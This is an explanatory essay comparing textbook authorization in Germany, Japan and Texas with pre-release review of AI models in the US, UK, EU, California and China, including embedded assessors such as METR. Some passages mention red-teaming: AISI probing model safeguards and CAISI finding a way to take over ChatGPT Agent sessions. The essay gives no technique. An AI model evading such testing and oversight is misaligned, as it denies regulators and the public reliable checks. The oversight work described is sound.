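
German states have exclusive power over schools. Stöber (2010), in *Schulbuchzulassung in Deutschland*, traces textbook approval to a Prussian regulation of 1763, which allowed country schools to use only books that the church authorities had approved. The Nazis centralised control and set up a national office to vet teaching materials for ideology. After the war the Allies approved schoolbooks until 1949, when they handed the task back to German authorities. East Germany kept central control, while the states took over in West Germany.

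Germany's states coordinate through a standing conference of education ministers, which agreed on common guidelines for textbook approval in 1951 and revised them in 1972. Most state laws now set similar requirements. A book must comply with the constitution and other laws, follow the state's curriculum and teach the subject in a way that suits the pupils' age and type of school. It should also be reasonably priced. Some states, such as Baden-Württemberg, explicitly require it to reflect current scholarship.

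The details vary a good deal from state to state. Rhineland-Palatinate expects textbooks to cover the responsibility of rich countries towards poorer ones, and to offer girls and boys up-to-date role models at work and at home. Throughout Germany, churches and other religious communities have a say in approving religious education textbooks.

The laws also differ in how they treat doubtful cases. North Rhine-Westphalia's ministry may approve a book only if it meets the conditions in the law, while Lower Saxony's may refuse one only on particular grounds. The conditions are much alike, but a borderline book should have a better chance in Lower Saxony, where the ministry has to justify a refusal. Lower Saxony's rule should therefore lead to fewer false rejections but more false passes than North Rhine-Westphalia's.

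German courts have upheld textbook authorization against claims that it is censorship. Stöber explains that the states' power over schools limits how far publishers and authors can rely on freedom of the press, and that a refused book can still be published. Japan's Supreme Court also reasoned that a refused book can still be published. That argument is more convincing for a historian with a general readership than for the publisher of a mathematics textbook for nine-year-olds, which nobody would buy except for school.

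### From two expert reports to a publisher's promise

Stöber describes Bavaria's review as perhaps the most extensive in Germany. A publisher sends the ministry two copies of the book. After a quick check that the application is complete, the ministry appoints two experienced teachers as reviewers, usually an older and a younger one from different parts of the state. Each has six weeks to write a report of 10 to 20 pages. The ministry gives them a 13-page catalogue of criteria and further notes on their subject, but the catalogue relies on words such as "appropriate", which each reviewer has to interpret.

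A Bavarian reviewer may recommend approval, refusal, or approval after very minor changes, such as cutting a sentence or replacing a passage. If the book needs larger changes, the reviewer must recommend refusal, even if a revised version would probably pass. In Japan a book with the same faults would go back to the publisher for revision, so refusal rates in the two places measure different things.

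The Bavarian ministry checks the reviewers' criticisms, settles any disagreements between them and sends the publisher both reports without the reviewers' names. The publisher pays the reviewers' fees. For a new edition, the publisher only has to report what has changed. If the ministry does not announce a formal review or a refusal within six months, the new edition counts as approved.

Other states have reduced the amount of review. Brandenburg requires individual expert review only in subjects such as history, geography and politics, and the reports are usually three to five pages long. Its approvals expire after five years unless the publisher applies for an extension. Thuringia normally uses no expert reports and examines a book only when officials doubt that it is suitable.

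Baden-Württemberg went further in 2007. For most books, the publisher now declares in writing that the book meets all the requirements, and a state institute checks every twelfth volume. Expert review remains compulsory for ethics and the social sciences, including history. The institute carried out 389 reviews in 2005 and later reported that the new rules had reduced its workload.

How well this works depends on what happens to a publisher that signs a false declaration. With one volume in 12 checked, a careless publisher has about an 8% chance of being caught on any one book. For some faults, the institute asks only for a correction at the next reprint, which costs little. When checks are rare and penalties are mild, publishers have little reason to be careful, so the system must rely largely on their concern for their reputation with teachers.

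According to Stöber's table, in February 2010 six states individually reviewed every book that needed approval: Bavaria, Bremen, Hesse, Lower Saxony, Rhineland-Palatinate and Saxony. Five others had simplified procedures for some or all books, and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania was planning to introduce them.

### The states that gave it up

The remaining four states had no authorization procedure. Berlin abolished its procedure in 2004, apparently to save money. The rules that replaced it are mostly about cost. If two books are much the same in content and method, a school must choose the cheaper one. Teachers must now ensure that a book is accurate, lawful and in line with the curriculum.

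Saarland ended authorization in the 2008–09 school year on the grounds that teachers, parents and pupils are responsible for their own schools. It had little to give up because, as a small state, it already accepted books approved in Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate and reviewed only those that publishers made specially for Saarland. Hamburg had issued only lists of recommended books, and stopped doing so in 2009.

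Schleswig-Holstein dropped its procedure at about the same time as Saarland, though its law still allows the ministry to bring one back. The most likely reason is that, according to Stöber, education ministries across Germany were moving from controlling what went into schools, such as textbooks, to testing what pupils had learned. A state that tests pupils has less reason to inspect every book.

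Germans have argued about authorization for two centuries. In 1987 the editors of a journal for history teachers called it a nightmare for publishers and authors, and wanted the states to reject only books that clearly broke basic standards. The textbook author Joachim Rohlfes complained in 1998 that reviewers decided behind closed doors, with no independent panel and no appeal. Christoph Stillemunkes, an official in Hesse, replied that authorization saves teachers the work of checking each book and protects them legally when they use it. Herbert Knepper, a former official in North Rhine-Westphalia, pointed out that a single school has too little buying power to make publishers write for its state's curriculum. His argument is strongest for subjects whose content differs between states, and weak for mathematics.

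Hartung's *Schulbuchauswahl und Lernmittelfreiheit in den deutschen Bundesländern im Kontext von Schülerpartizipation* (2014) also counted 12 states with an authorization procedure and the same four without. That study and Stöber's both came from the Georg Eckert Institute, a German centre for textbook research, and both predicted further loosening, so the number may now be lower than 12. Hesse still authorizes books, and the *Schulbücherkatalog* (2025) from its ministry, the Hessisches Ministerium für Kultus, Bildung und Chancen, lists the ones from which schools must choose.

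The lists leave schools plenty of choice. In 2014 Lower Saxony had 13 approved books for ninth-grade German at its academic secondary schools. In most states the teachers of a subject choose the books together. Rhineland-Palatinate gives the decision to a committee of three teachers, three parents and three pupils. The head of one school's parents' council told Hartung that some pupils came extremely well prepared and others didn't turn up.

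### What the Bavarian files show

Rohlfes was complaining about a process that few outsiders could observe. *Nationalsozialismus im Schulgeschichtsbuch*, a study of how Bavarian history textbooks treated Nazism, uses the ministry's own files to show how the process worked in more than 60 approval cases from 1949 to the 1970s. The ministry and the publishers each had their own interests in how a case went. Reviewers bargained with authors and publishers over how to interpret the Nazi period, and could act as gatekeepers for the official version of history.

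Overall, the reviews made the books more alike, but individual verdicts were fairly random because most reviewers handled only one or two books. A teacher who reviews a single textbook has no earlier cases to compare it with, and the publisher cannot know what that teacher will dislike.

The verdicts were random but the books were similar, possibly because publishers who could not predict their reviewer left out anything that any reviewer might object to. Reviewers' habits also seem to have outlasted the period. Bavaria's 2009 criteria included an instruction that reviewers not lecture authors and publishers on the subject, which suggests that some still did.

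### Japan and Germany on the five questions

The table answers the first section's five questions for Japan and for three German states, using Stöber's account of the German rules in 2010.

| | Japan | Bavaria | Baden-Württemberg | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | National ministry | State parliament and ministry | State parliament and ministry | State parliament and school authority |
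| Who examines the book? | Ministry specialists and a council | Two teachers | An outside expert for ethics and social sciences; otherwise the publisher, with spot checks | Teachers at the school |
| Who decides? | Minister, on the council's advice | State ministry | State institute | The school |
| What does a refusal do? | Bars the book as a textbook nationwide | Bars it in Bavaria | Bars it in Baden-Württemberg | That school does not use it |
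| What happens after approval? | Corrections, and a new review about every four years | Ministry checks changes in new editions | Publisher may have to make corrections at the next reprint | The school can switch books |

Japan's permanent specialists see many books in their subject, so they are better placed than Bavaria's teachers to treat similar books alike. But if a specialist is wrong about something, every publisher in the country may have to print the same mistake. Bavaria's reviewers change, so their mistakes are less likely to appear in every book.

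A mistaken refusal also does more damage in Japan than in Germany, because it keeps the book out of schools nationwide. A book that Bavaria refuses can still be used in Hesse or Berlin, and its record there gives Bavarian officials some evidence about whether they were right. The German system costs publishers more, since they may need a separate application, and sometimes a separate edition, for each state. Saarland used to avoid much of this expense by accepting its neighbours' approvals, but a state that does so will also approve books its neighbours approved by mistake.

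## Who examines AI models before release, and what can they stop?

A Japanese publisher needs the education minister's approval before schools can use its textbook, but most AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval. American and British government testers see a model before release only if the developer lets them. The European Union and California place legal duties on developers, but a developer that thinks it has met them can release its model. China is the exception, because a company there needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public.

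| Reviewer | Who writes the standard? | Who examines the model? | Can the reviewer refuse a release? | What happens after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | The agencies, in secret | The agencies, if the developer agrees | No | The government has used export controls to force a withdrawal |
| UK's AISI | AISI | AISI, if the developer agrees | No | AISI can keep testing |
| European Union | EU law and a code of practice | The developer, often with outside evaluators | No | The European Commission can fine the developer or order a withdrawal |
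| California | The developer, within limits set by law | The developer | No | The developer reports serious incidents, and the state can sue |
| China | The internet regulator and a standards committee | The developer, then officials | Yes | Officials can order changes or suspend the service |
| Assessors inside AI companies | The assessor and the company | The assessor | No | The assessor publishes its findings |

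### What the American order sets up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the federal government's plan for reviewing frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", in practice how well it can break into or defend computer systems. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models reach it and so count as "covered frontier models". The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to learn how its model did.

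Secrecy is easier to justify for this benchmark than for a textbook standard, because a published set of hacking tasks could help criminals, and developers could train their models on it. But with the benchmark secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether the threshold is sensible.

A high score on the NSA's benchmark marks a model as dangerous enough to deserve attention, unlike a high score on a textbook rubric, which is a reason to approve the book. The order sets no higher threshold above which a model should not be released. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

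The framework lets developers cooperate with the government in three ways. They can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government access only two days in advance would still be taking part.

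The Congressional Research Service points out that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, if agencies define covered models narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. Developers also have a reason to decline, since taking part may expose them to probing questions about a model's design, training data and internal test results.

Under its last clause, section 3 of the order cannot be read to authorize any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so federal testers working under the order cannot refuse a release. However, the clause applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

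### Stopping a model with export controls

The government soon used one of those other powers. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it had disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all its customers. It had received an export control directive to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic may have cut off Americans too because it could not reliably tell its customers' nationalities. The law firm now advises AI companies to consider checking nationality.

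A senior Trump administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

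The American government can stop a frontier model for at least 18 days. But Congress wrote export control law to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners, and the law is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for anyone to use. A Japanese publisher whose textbook is about to fail review gets the reasons in advance and can rebut them, but Executive Order 14409 gives AI developers no such right and explicitly creates no rights enforceable in court.

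The episode probably makes the voluntary framework less voluntary in practice, because a developer deciding whether to let the government examine a model now knows that officials have another way to act if they are unhappy with its release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance.

### The hidden framework and the September pact

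The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Its tests measure models' offensive hacking abilities, and companies take part voluntarily (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

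On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a separate pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, outside audits, and a committee of independent board members to review progress. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

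The pact originally had no dates. In early December the companies accepted some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By December 31, 2026**, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

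There is no deadline for the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and receive the first report years later without breaking its promise.

The auditors will mainly check that a company's controls work. They have no power to approve or refuse a particular model. Companies also appear free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

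The nearest textbook equivalent to the American pact is Baden-Württemberg's system of publishers' declarations, but that state makes spot checks. No public body checks compliance with the American pact yet, though Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board's powers are unclear.

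### CAISSI's small budget

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is the American body whose work looks most like a textbook examiner's. It tests models for dangerous abilities, develops methods for others to use and is the AI industry's point of contact in the government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that mostly writes standards and does not enforce them.

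Its access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the companies. Early agreements let NIST test major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results or include every frontier developer.

CAISI can persuade a developer to fix a problem. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre's testers had found a way to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and that the company had fixed the flaw within one business day. A Japanese textbook examiner's opinion has much the same result, but OpenAI, unlike a textbook publisher, was free to ignore CAISI.

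CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. Texas pays a bonus of $40 per pupil for approved textbooks, which would cost the same amount for 250,000 pupils, a small minority of those in its public schools. CAISSI also has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months.

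By August CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. Publication matters a great deal when a reviewer cannot block a release. EdReports has no power over publishers either, but school districts can read its reviews and buy a different book. If CAISI's findings stay private, only the developer and the government can act on them.

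Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI, the civilian centre set up to test models. It gives the NSA's director the decision on covered models and has the agencies consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the process. The order therefore puts an intelligence agency, which rarely explains its conclusions in public, ahead of the civilian centre.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

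The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department. Its staff test models for skills that could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. They also try to get around the safeguards meant to make a model refuse harmful requests.

AISI's larger budget lets it hire its own researchers and build its own tests. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. They compared each model's performance with that of earlier models, so readers could see how fast the models were improving but not whether a given level of performance was acceptable.

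AISI is deliberately not a regulator, and from the start it has declined to certify any system as safe or to take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. A textbook examiner in Virginia advises a board that can withhold approval, whereas AISI gives its findings to the developer, who decides whether to release the system.

Companies choose whether to give AISI access, and they can limit how much of a model it sees and for how long. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but in early December 2026 the government refused to make testing mandatory.

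The main advantage of a voluntary system for a body like AISI is that developers may share more with testers who cannot punish them, including early versions of a model and details of its safeguards. But the developers with the most to hide are also the most likely to stay away. This leaves a gap in the record, as it did in Texas when textbook publishers could withdraw a book that was heading for rejection.

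### Europe's duties and penalties

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can release a general-purpose model without getting permission first. The Act does impose duties on them, and it gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, strong powers over developers that neglect those duties.

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the material they used for training. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Under the act, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks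 it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, unlike the NSA's secret benchmark, and a developer knows in advance whether its model will cross it. But computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. As developers learn to train better models with less computing power, more models that deserve scrutiny could fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model itself, but it has to identify the model first.

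A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet their legal duties. Developers that sign it write their own safety frameworks and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it had to show by other means that it met the same legal duties.

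These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

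Unlike Japan, which reviews mostly before release, Europe therefore does most of its reviewing afterward. Europe's approach avoids delaying good models, so it should produce few false rejections, but the public may use a bad model for some time before regulators in Brussels act.

### California's trust in developers

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, leaves even more to developers. It covers those that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must each publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and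 of any outside evaluators' role in them.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. If a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

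According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), the state trusts companies under the law to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

California currently relies much more on trust than on verification. The law requires a developer to disclose whether outside evaluators took part, but not to hire any. No official has to test the model or repeat the developer's tests. A developer may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, and these could include the details an outsider would need to spot a mistake. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

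Because developers write their own frameworks, the law also gives them a reason to be vague. A developer can get into trouble for skipping a specific test it promised, but it is much harder to show that it broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. Bavaria's reviewers had a similar problem with "appropriate" in their catalogue of criteria, but the ministry had chosen that word and two teachers decided what it meant.

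### China's registration of chatbots

China has the closest thing to textbook authorization for AI. Its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that use a model only for research or internal work. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, such services include any general-purpose chatbot.

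The company first assesses its own model. It then applies to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews the paperwork, tests the model and passes the application to the national office for a final decision. An approved service receives a registration number, which the company must display to users. Companies that build on another company's registered model go through a simpler local procedure.

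A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks the company must test for, in five categories. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the country's image and support for separatism. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical information.

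| Test | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A developer could pass the second test by making its chatbot refuse to discuss Chinese politics or history at all. But the third test includes questions on those subjects, and the chatbot has to answer nearly all of them. The standard therefore penalises excessive caution as well as excessive freedom, which few textbook rubrics do.

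The pass marks are too loose for the test to be much use in detecting rare failures. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, whereas Kaur's hypothetical regulator wanted 915 harmless answers out of 915. The test is better suited to checking how a chatbot usually handles politically sensitive subjects than to finding an unusual request that makes it help with a weapon.

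Officials test models themselves rather than relying only on the company's own results. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were questioning models from large companies and start-ups, including on politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. Florida similarly rejected mathematics textbooks in 2022 without at first giving their publishers specific reasons.

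The regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, including 238 registered that year. Its lists include only services that passed, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate as they can for Japanese textbooks. They also cannot read the officials' objections, which Japan's ministry displays after each round.

A refusal is also more restrictive in China than in Japan. A textbook refused in Japan can still be sold to the general public, but a Chinese company whose chatbot fails review cannot lawfully offer it to the public in China.

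### Assessors inside the companies

Some AI companies have also invited private reviewers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic may require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

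OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning published after the release can't influence it.

None of these assessors can refuse a release, but they may learn things that a government tester with a few weeks' access would miss. An assessor who works alongside the staff can see both an awkward test result and how the company responds to it. Because METR is present at both companies, it can also compare them. Bavaria's reviewers mostly couldn't make such comparisons, since they judged only one or two textbooks each.

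Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot remove its examiners, while METR can study an unreleased model only as long as the developer allows it. EdReports can review any textbook on sale without the publisher's permission.

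## How does politics shape what reviewers decide?

Government reviewers depend on politicians, who appoint them, pay them and can change their rules, whereas assessors such as METR depend on AI companies for access. Politicians and campaigners have taken control of textbook review by choosing the reviewers, rewriting the standard or overriding the reviewers' decisions.

A board that overrides a reviewer's verdict affects one book, usually in public, while rewriting the standard affects every book written to it, and even an honest examiner must then enforce the change. Political influence is hardest to detect when it works through the choice of reviewers, because nobody knows what the people who weren't chosen would have decided.

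### Choosing the reviewers

Texas voters elect the State Board of Education, so they can replace the people who decide on textbooks. In November 2026 they turned an 11–4 Republican majority into an 8–7 Democratic one. The Democrat won the last seat to be settled by 569 votes, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The Texas state board of education flips Democratic*. The centre campaigns for the teaching of evolution and has often opposed the board's conservatives. In 2027 the new majority will vote on social studies textbooks and begin an overhaul of the mathematics standards, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Dems celebrate flipping State Board of Education after final concession* (2026).

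The governor also has some influence, because the governor can appoint the board's chair, subject to confirmation by the state senate. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa is a Democrat. In 2007 Rick Perry, a Republican governor, appointed as chair Don McLeroy, a dentist who believed in young-earth creationism.

Politics can also affect the permanent staff. Christine Comer, the Texas Education Agency's director of science, resigned under pressure in November 2007. Agency officials accused her of misconduct and insubordination, while Comer and others believed she was forced out because of the dispute over teaching creationism. Whoever was right, colleagues who thought she had lost her job over evolution had a reason to be careful about the subject.

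CAISSI, the American AI testing centre, has had more turnover than any textbook board described here. It has lost two directors since April 2026, and the head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

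None of this shows that anyone has altered a test result. But the two former officials who described the new arrangement to the Associated Press called it informal, and that is a problem in itself because the public may never find out if a White House official pressures a tester in conversation. A Texas board member who wants to overrule the experts has to vote in public, and her constituents can then vote against her.

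A government can also choose the reviewers by controlling who sees the product. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI, the British testing institute, until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the account of the request to Politico. The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior American official defended it by saying that the companies were American and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

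A government may reasonably want to see a dangerous model before its allies do, but if a company releases a model soon after the American tests, Britain's AISI may have no time for its own pre-deployment review. The US administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting Washington.

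The episode weakens one argument for having several reviewers, because Sah and Stiglitz's calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. AISI and CAISSI have different staff and budgets, but one White House office could interrupt AISI's access while the office's director was gaining influence over CAISSI.

### Rewriting the standard

Working groups of teachers in Texas approved new English standards, which the state education agency posted online on May 15, 2008. Eight days later the state's board rejected them by 9 votes to 6. Education Week (2008) reported that the same nine members then approved a different document, which had been completed the previous evening and which most of the board had received only a few hours before. Publishers would use that document to write their books for 2010.

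The board's revision of the social studies standards in 2010 was slower and much more famous. Teams of teachers, academics and others drafted the standards with help from "expert reviewers" the board had named. *Standards Debate Puts Texas Board in Hot Seat* (Robelen, 2010) reports that the board considered about 500 amendments between January and May. Successful amendments from the conservative bloc required schools to describe the conservative revival of the 1980s and 1990s, and encouraged pupils to question the separation of church and state. Another had pupils evaluate efforts by bodies such as the United Nations to undermine American sovereignty.

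Six of the nine educators on the committee for high school American history wrote of their "collective disgust" at the board's changes to their draft. The final votes were mostly 9–5 on party lines. McLeroy, a leader of the conservatives, had lost a primary election in March but was still a member when the board approved the standards in May.

*The State of State U.S. History Standards 2011* (2011), a review by the Fordham Institute, gave the Texas standards a D. It found that they listed sectionalism and states' rights before slavery as causes of the Civil War and never mentioned the Ku Klux Klan. They referred to racial segregation only once, briefly noting that it ended in the armed forces in 1948. The institute leans conservative, so its criticism of a Republican board is hard to dismiss as partisan. Education Week (2011) reported that the board's chairwoman, Gail Lowe, disagreed that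 the state had ignored slavery, segregation and native people.

Politics was only one cause of the low grade. The Fordham reviewers also complained that the standards broke history into themes and long lists of names, a habit they associated with educators on the left. They thought the board had kept the worst of that approach and added its own talking points.

The standards outlasted many of the people who had voted for them. The American Historical Association (2019) explained that teachers had little time for anything else because the state's tests are based on the standards. When the board trimmed the standards in 2018, it still listed states' rights and sectionalism as contributing causes of the Civil War.

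In June 2026 the board went further and chose some of the reading itself, voting 9 to 4, with two members absent, for a mandatory list that includes Bible stories for children as young as six. It also rewrote the social studies standards up to eighth grade, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Bible Stories, Revamped History for Texas Public Schools Approved* (2026). The list applies to more than five million pupils and also includes *Charlotte's Web* and *Great Expectations*, according to CBS News' *Texas board approves adding Bible stories to required reading*. Parents can withdraw a child from the lessons, but the state may still test the child on the material.

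The new social studies standards drop a sixth-grade course on world cultures and give more time to Texas and the United States. Supporters wanted to remove teaching they thought trained children to hate their country. Before the vote, Edison (2026) reported in *Texas may require more Bible stories, change history lessons in public schools* that historians had found factual errors in the draft. One passage listed the forced relocation and imprisonment of Japanese families during the Second World War among the "contributions" to the American war effort.

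The Texas State Board of Education postponed four high school courses in June but approved a high school rewrite later in the year. Seward (2026) reports in *Democrats poised to narrowly flip Texas State Board of Education* that pupils will have to learn that "radical Islam" motivated the September 11 attacks and will study the Prophet Muhammad's "brutal" military campaigns.

Texas will not begin to phase in these changes until the 2030–31 school year, which gives the new majority time to reopen them. That delay protects pupils from a sudden change of political direction, but publishers have to start writing well before 2030 for standards that the next board may not keep. South Korean publishers of AI-powered textbooks took a similar risk and lost when their government changed in 2025.

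Japan's government changed its textbook standard in January 2014. Textbooks must now reflect the government's official view on a subject if it has one. They must also tell pupils when scholars have no commonly accepted view, for instance on how many people died in a massacre. *The Abe Government and the 2014 Screening* (Tawara, 2015) compares history books before and after the first review under the new rules.

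| Subject | Publisher's draft | After review |
|---|---|---|
| "Comfort women", whom the army kept in wartime brothels | Women from Korea and Taiwan had to travel with the army and could not act freely | The term appears only in a reprinted government statement |
| Killings of Koreans after the 1923 earthquake | Police, soldiers and vigilantes killed several thousand | Officials at the time counted more than 230 victims of vigilantes; the total may be several thousand, but there is no accepted view |
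| An 1899 law on the Ainu, an indigenous people | The government took their land | The government gave them land |

Tawara is a party to the dispute, because he wrote for a campaign network that had set up Manabisha, the publisher of the passage on comfort women. The changes he quotes are still informative. The revised earthquake passage is clumsy but arguably more precise. The change to the Ainu passage is harder to defend, because the ministry had accepted the original wording in its previous review and Tawara says most historians agree with it.

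The rule also influenced passages that reviewers never had to correct. Only one of the existing history books discussed Japan's territorial disputes. After the ministry changed its guidance on the subject, nearly every publisher added a section. Every new section gave the Japanese government's position without mentioning the claims of China or South Korea. But Tawara conceded that most publishers had not moved as far towards the nationalists' version of history as his network had feared.

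Japan's rule refers to the government's view, so the cabinet can change what textbooks must contain without changing the rule. In April 2021 the cabinet decided that "comfort women" was a better term than "military comfort women". It also objected to statements that Japan had forcibly taken away Korean wartime labourers. Publishers then amended books that the ministry had already approved.

The education minister told parliament that year that textbooks could refer to historical events only "as recognized by the government", according to FCCJ's *Documentary chronicles textbook approval system's effect on education* (2022). The ministry later said books could also include other opinions. In practice, publishers can still use the discouraged terms by presenting them as some people's opinion.

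Under this rule, the ministry has less need to win an argument about scholarship. Ienaga won his case over Unit 731 by showing that officials had been wrong about the state of research. An author today may have to include the government's view even if the research supports her own.

The American government has also written a contested standard for AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

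The order works through purchasing, as textbook adoption does in Texas. A developer can ignore it and sell to everyone except the federal government. A developer that accepts a federal contract may have to pay for the model's removal if the government ends the contract over a breach of the principles.

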